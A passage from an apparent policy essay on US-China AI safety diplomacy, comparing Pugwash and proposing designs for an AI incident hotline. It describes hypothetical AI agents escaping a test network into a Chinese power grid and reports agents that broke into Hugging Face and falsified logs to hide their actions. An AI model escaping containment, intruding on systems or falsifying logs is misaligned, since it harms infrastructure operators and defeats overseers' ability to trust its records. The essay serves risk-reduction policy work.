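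### Scientists and former officials

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading researchers from China and the West, without government delegations. They met in England in October 2023, Beijing in March 2024, Venice that September and Shanghai in July 2025. Participants have included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

Participants at the Beijing meeting agreed on "red lines" for AI. No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, take steps to gain undue power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about any of this. At the Venice meeting, they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, but neither the red lines nor this request is binding on AI laboratories.

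The Beijing meeting may have influenced Chinese policy. Six months later, the first edition of China's safety framework included a loss-of-control scenario similar to the scientists' list. Some signatories also had access to officials. They included Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who chairs a government expert committee on AI governance. But the same fears were common in English-language research and had come up at Bletchley, so the framework's drafters could have got them elsewhere.

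The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired American general who then headed Brookings, led it at first. The two sides have discussed human control of weapons. They also published a glossary, because Chinese and American experts were using the same words to mean different things. The glossary looks more valuable now that the two governments disagree about whether to call the subject AI or "super intelligence".

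People sometimes credit unofficial talks like these with preparing the presidents' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The talks probably made the idea familiar in Beijing, but American officials had also pressed for the promise. In May 2026 Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that takes part in the dialogue, called a sweeping US-China framework "unrealistic" and recommended narrow steps, including a way to communicate about AI incidents. The governments announced such a channel four months later, but several others had proposed it too.

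### Pugwash

Pugwash has left much better evidence, because historians have had access to its archives. It began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of that name to discuss nuclear weapons. After that, they and their successors usually met at least once a year.

In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting jointly proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors to check for secret underground nuclear tests. Khrushchev took up the idea that December and offered to allow three of them in the Soviet Union. The proposal failed because the two governments could not agree on how many inspections should accompany the detectors, and their 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

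The argument over missile defence took longer to settle. At a Pugwash meeting in 1964, American scientists argued that missile defences would make the race worse, because the other side would build more missiles to get through them. Their Soviet colleagues mostly disagreed. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still told President Johnson that defensive weapons were harmless, but by 1972 his government had signed a treaty limiting them. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), credits the change to Soviet scientists who were persuaded in these exchanges and then lobbied their leaders. The cost and technical problems of the defences around Moscow also help to explain it, as does the fear that the Americans would build better ones.

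If Evangelista is even partly right, Pugwash worked more by changing what one side thought was dangerous than by making the two sides trust each other. In the stag hunt, this kind of talk reduces how much the two sides must trust each other before they will hold back. It also took eight years, which is a long time in AI.

Pugwash scientists had access to the US government that scientists in today's AI dialogues may lack. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow meeting in late 1960 and became Kennedy's science adviser weeks later. Several Chinese participants in the AI dialogues advise their government or have served in it. The best-known Western participants, such as Bengio and Hinton, have far less access to the White House.

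## Proposals for an AI incident channel and the objections to them

The American and Chinese governments announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026 but did not explain how it would work. Researchers in both countries had already suggested designs. Nobody has run such a channel, so these designs are informed guesses, many by former officials or people with years of experience in unofficial talks. The designs are all meant to let officials warn each other quickly, but they differ on what should trigger a warning and whether civilians or soldiers should answer it.

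### The IAPS design

After the Beijing summit in May, Karson and Koh of the research institute IAPS published a plan for a narrow channel between the two countries. They define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, and so "endangers human life or property" badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. A model that slowly gets worse doesn't count. The channel would also exclude clearly hostile acts by either government, and officials would not use it to argue over blame.

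Notice would be voluntary. Karson and Koh want three tiers of use, each with its own procedure. They borrow a distinction from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. These activities need different speeds, since a warning about agents inside a power grid can't wait for a committee's approval the way an exchange about testing methods can.

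Supporters of the channel also want staff to use it regularly for non-emergency messages, so that it works when something goes wrong. The usual precedent is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, whose staff exchange short, standard messages. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, adds that writing standard messages for AI would make the US and Chinese governments think about technical and organisational questions they have so far avoided.

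Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department host the American end, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has testing agreements with the main American laboratories. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator. Karson and Koh prefer civilian hosts because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts. By the autumn, however, Bessent's Treasury and He Lifeng's trade team were running the talks, so other agencies may end up hosting the channel.

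*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a later and more ambitious IAPS plan by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing dialogue that would agree on definitions, exchange information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Karson Elmgren also helped write the earlier plan. The dialogue's working groups would include company representatives and cybersecurity officials, including military ones. Its model is the 1998 maritime agreement between the U.S. and Chinese militaries, which has lasted but has a poor record in emergencies.

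### Civilians or soldiers

Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, proposes a simpler start in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The relevant agencies would name emergency contacts, which Xiao thinks could grow into a fuller crisis mechanism. The governments could do this in a week, but the contacts would be of little use if they had no authority to say anything.

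Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a dedicated military hotline because automated cyberattacks and defences could escalate too fast for people to intervene. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes his plan, which also includes a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, the US and China could both promise human control but mean different things.

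Some accidents clearly call for a military line. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* describes a hypothetical American autonomous system that loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military would want to tell the Chinese military that the system's behaviour was unintended, and an internet regulator would be the wrong office to call. The regulator would be the right contact if a company's AI agents broke into a bank. Godek and Elmgren would therefore adapt the existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world and use the new dialogue for other AI incidents.

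Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, puts model testing first in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder found the results similar to his company's. Shared tests would make a hotline more useful, because an official who hears that a "highly capable" model has escaped needs to know what "highly capable" means. According to Kelly and colleagues, the Institute for Security and Technology, whose staff want Washington and Beijing to talk regularly, has a project called CATALINK to build a crisis communications system that can withstand disruption. Such a system would help if the incident had damaged the networks that normally carry warnings.

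### What should trigger a notice

Experts quoted in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, by the broadcaster VOA, gave different thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo expects the trigger to be an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that American and Chinese negotiators discussed another test in September, which was whether the other country could mistake an AI system's actions for an attack.

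The choice matters in practice. This is roughly how each threshold would apply to three invented cases:

| Trigger | Agents enter a power company's network but break nothing | An agent accidentally shuts down a hospital | Criminals steal a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an agent | Notify | Notify | No notice |
| Serious physical or economic harm | No notice | Notify | No notice yet |
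| Danger needing an urgent, large-scale response (Karson and Koh) | Unclear | Unclear | Notify |
| An act that could look like an attack | Notify | Notify | No notice |

If governments had to report every unauthorised login, staff would send so many notices that a serious one might go unread. Under a rule that covered only serious harm, Washington would not report the agents in the power company's network, although Beijing might already be planning its response. The "could look like an attack" test is best for preventing war, but it requires officials to guess how the other government would see an event. It also misses the stolen model, so the governments would need a separate rule for theft.

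The two governments would also have to decide which of them should report an incident. Bessent's version covers serious incidents involving each country's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). But if a gang in a third country downloads an open Chinese model and uses it to attack an American port, the Chinese government may know less about the attack than the port's operators do. A sensible rule would require whichever government learns something useful to pass it on, regardless of who made the model.

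### An escaped agent in a power grid

Christopher LaRoche asked how one government could assure the other that an agent's escape was not a deliberate attack. Suppose an American company is testing how well its agents can hack. At 2 a.m. in Beijing, some of them escape through a badly configured test network and enter the control system of a power company in southern China. They have not switched anything off, and no official ordered the intrusion.

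The power company may well be the first to notice an intrusion from American servers. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour, so Beijing could hear of it by 3 a.m. The laboratory might find out much later, because its own records could be wrong. VOA notes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs to try to hide their actions. The channel should therefore carry questions as well as warnings, so that a Chinese official can send the Americans a list of internet addresses and ask whether they recognise them.

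If an engineer at the laboratory noticed the strange traffic, the company would tell the American testing centre under the first IAPS plan, and a duty officer at the State Department would send a written notice to the Chinese foreign ministry and the CAC. The CAC's technicians need the notice at the same time as the diplomats because they can act on it before anyone has decided what it means politically.

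The Americans could say more as they learned more:

| Beijing time | What they have learned | What they could say |
|---|---|---|
| 3.30 a.m. | An American company's agents are in a Chinese power network | Whose agents they are, when they got in, which addresses they are using, and that the cause is under investigation |
| 5 a.m. | The company can stop the agents it has found | When their traffic will end, and that other copies may still be running |
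| Next day | How the agents entered the power company's system | Where the weakness is, so that the power company can fix it |
| Two weeks later | Why the test network failed to hold them | The cause, and what the company has changed |

Jiang's hotline would let officials explain whether an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*. "Still under investigation" is the best first answer, because an official who calls an operation an accident and retracts it hours later will be hard to believe afterwards. Even the statement that no government agency was involved takes time to check, since intelligence agencies don't tell the State Department about all their operations.

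Chinese officials would have little reason to accept an assurance without evidence, because a government that had launched an attack would give one too. Suppose they begin by thinking an accident and an attack equally likely, and expect a government to send reassurance 80 per cent of the time after an accident and 60 per cent of the time after an attack. Receiving reassurance would then raise their estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 per cent to only 57 per cent.

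Now suppose the Americans reveal the weakness and the agents stop at exactly the promised minute. An attacker would rarely want to give up its way into a grid. If innocent governments would do both 70 per cent of the time and attackers 10 per cent, the estimated chance that the Americans are innocent rises to 88 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a useful notice needs details that the recipient can check and that an attacker would want to keep secret.

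The same accident would be more dangerous if the agents had reached a military network. Al-Sayed points out that American policy leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with very serious effects, possibly including cyberattacks. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that both leaders should quickly be told of incidents involving nuclear command systems. In that case, the technicians should send their notice while the presidents' staff arrange a call.

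### False notices

A government could break into a rival's power grid on purpose, call it an accident and hope that the defenders relax while its hackers complete the attack. Much of this danger disappears if notices never include a request to stop defending the grid. The power company should remove the AI agents regardless of who sent them. The notice should affect only Beijing's decision on whether to retaliate, and under a voluntary scheme without commitments, Beijing could still do so.

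A patient attacker could still reveal one way in and keep another secret. Catching this would require verification, such as having outside experts examine the laboratory's records and computers. Neither government is likely to let its rival's experts do this soon, and a neutral team would take weeks to find anything. Good design can make lying in an emergency harder and riskier, but can't rule it out.

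Regular notices would also make silence informative. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) argues that a rival's departure from behaviour both sides expect can serve as an early warning. If Washington had reported ten small escapes and then said nothing about a large one, Beijing would have reason to worry.

A channel can be of some use even when the two governments have little trust in each other. In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended their nuclear risk centres' work to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 President Obama used the connection to warn President Putin about interference in the American election. The message was an accusation, but Obama could be sure that it had arrived.

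### Secrets and weaknesses

The details that make a notice believable are also the most revealing. If the agents got in through an unknown flaw in a common industrial controller, describing the flaw to Beijing would help the power company but also give Chinese hackers a way into every American factory with the same controller. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required companies to report such flaws to the government within 48 hours, and Microsoft has suggested that state hackers benefit. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, so Beijing could have the same worry about a notice it sent to Washington.

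Singer thinks that even in calm discussions of testing, the two sides should not reveal how they get models to disclose sensitive data, or the specialised biological knowledge that could make a model more dangerous. He wants the US government to work closely with AI developers so that officials don't give away secrets by mistake.

An incident notice could follow a similar rule. The first message would give addresses and times, which help the defender but reveal little about the model. The sender could wait a few days to disclose a widely shared flaw while its own companies fixed it, unless somebody was in immediate danger. The drawback is that early notices would be less convincing. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information, and he is probably right, because one leaked notice would give both countries' security agencies a reason to stop cooperating.

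Companies have commercial secrets to protect too. Xiao describes how China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. A company that admits to an escape may fear similar bans by customers at home and abroad.

### Chips in exchange for safety

American sceptics expect Beijing to treat the channel as a favour and ask for chips in return. Singer says the United States should refuse that bargain, as it did in 2024. Karson and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to fear AI incidents about equally, because then neither would need a reward for taking part. They see encouraging signs in China's emergency planning and in Xi's references to technological loss of control.

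China may not yet be as worried about AI risks as the United States is. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating, and said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". If Chinese leaders agree with Xu, they may see the channel mainly as something the Americans want. His remark also shows that warnings about advanced AI can make a company that is behind want to catch up.

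Xiao suggests that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, but does not ask for chips. Washington would give up little by agreeing to this, though its November chip rule went against the suggestion. Some Americans would still see even a short delay as a concession. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists chip controls, open models and Chinese access to American models among the issues the two sides need to address for the talks to go well.

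Designers can make a bargain over the channel less likely by ensuring that it requires little of either government and can run between meetings without a new agreement each time. If Beijing insists on chips anyway, no design will help, and American leaders will have to decide whether the channel is worth that concession.

### Chinese fears of being held back

Thorbecke reports that Beijing, for its part, sees American calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back. An incident channel by itself limits nobody's research, and Karson and Koh want it to give neither side an advantage. But a Chinese laboratory might reasonably fear that if it admitted to an escape, Washington would blacklist it or use the admission to argue for banning Chinese models.

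The governments could promise not to use notices as grounds for sanctions. The United States has a similar arrangement for its own pilots, who can report many of their mistakes to NASA confidentially and usually avoid a penalty. Pilots trust it because it has lasted for decades under American law, but a promise to Beijing would depend on each new president, and Congress could ignore it. Removing the fear of sanctions would therefore take a political change that the channel's designers can't make.

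Fear of punishment also keeps researchers away. Xiao writes that experts need places to compare methods without putting their future travel or their employers at risk, and suggests meeting online or in third countries. Such meetings would be easier to arrange than protection from sanctions.

### Facts that companies hold

A government can't report an escape it doesn't know about. The Soviet Union and the United States owned the missiles that their risk centres exchanged notices about, but private companies own most frontier models. Al-Sayed considers the nuclear approach pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies. No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, and the voluntary standards of September 2026 set no reporting deadlines. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force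 is working on ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator.

California and New York have gone further. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva research centre GCSP, explains that California requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", including model theft and loss of control, and that New York's law gives them about 72 hours to report. California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those deadlines may suit an investigation, but in the power grid example Beijing would have known within an hour.

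China has stronger powers over its companies. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). But several Chinese agencies share oversight, some lack technical skill, and many of the best experts work at institutes that can't demand a company's internal records. Xiao calls this problem an "expertise-authority gap" and sees it in both countries.

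Chinese companies also tell the public less. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) examined 30 companies and found that 60 per cent of the American ones and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks from their products. Chinese companies may still report privately to their government, so the finding is weak evidence of what Beijing knows. But Americans have less public information they can use to check a Chinese notice.

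Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and follow up, an agreement between leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process". Lack of money is part of the problem. Delo puts the American testing centre's annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's institute, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one.

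Karson and Koh accept that domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped, but they don't want to wait for it to improve, because setting up a channel also takes time. That seems right for test messages and shared forms, but for real incidents the channel will work only as well as the laws and agencies behind it.

### False comfort

A working hotline might persuade leaders that they have dealt with the danger. A government could approve a riskier test because it could always warn the other side, or it could point to the dialogue when voters asked for regulation. War on the Rocks notes that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. Al-Sayed worries that messages between governments would draw attention away from the companies whose failures caused the incidents.

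The reviews that Godek and Elmgren propose could help if officials used them to ask for specific changes. After the power grid incident, for example, the Chinese delegation could ask whether the laboratory now tests hacking agents on computers with no internet connection. The American and Soviet navies used their annual meetings this way. A Soviet captain could see whether the Americans had stopped a dangerous manoeuvre, but a Chinese official can't see inside an American laboratory, so somebody independent would have to check the answer.

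The governments could at least measure whether the line works by recording how long each test message takes to reach a technician who understands it. A fast reply would be evidence that communication is good, but not that the next model is safer.

### The motives for racing

None of this gives a government a direct reason to slow down. War on the Rocks describes the planned dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures that would neither restrain AI development nor change the balance of power. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be about as much as US-China relations allow. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. In JawaPos' *AS dan Tiongkok Siapkan Jalur Peringatan AI untuk Cegah Krisis* (2026), Su Lian Jye, an analyst at the consultancy Omdia, calls the dialogue a good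 start but doubts it will settle disputes over distillation, prices and the pace of development.

Supporters can answer that a channel would be worth having even if it didn't slow the race. In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) takes a position between people who want full treaties and people who expect progress only if China is desperate. He argues that the United States and China can cooperate without trust or consensus, and that doing nothing would be worse than either a modest agreement or an overambitious one.

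Others want the talks to address the pace of AI development. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research may help the two governments make room to keep AI under human control despite the competition. Incident reports could help if they convinced both governments that haste was causing accidents. In a stag hunt, each would then need less trust in the other before holding back.

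A limit on AI development would need things the incident channel lacks, including a way to check that both sides were keeping to the limit. Neither government has agreed to such checks. If negotiators do discuss the pace of development, they should keep it out of the incident channel's rules and meetings, so that a dispute over pace is less likely to stop either government from answering a warning about escaped AI agents.
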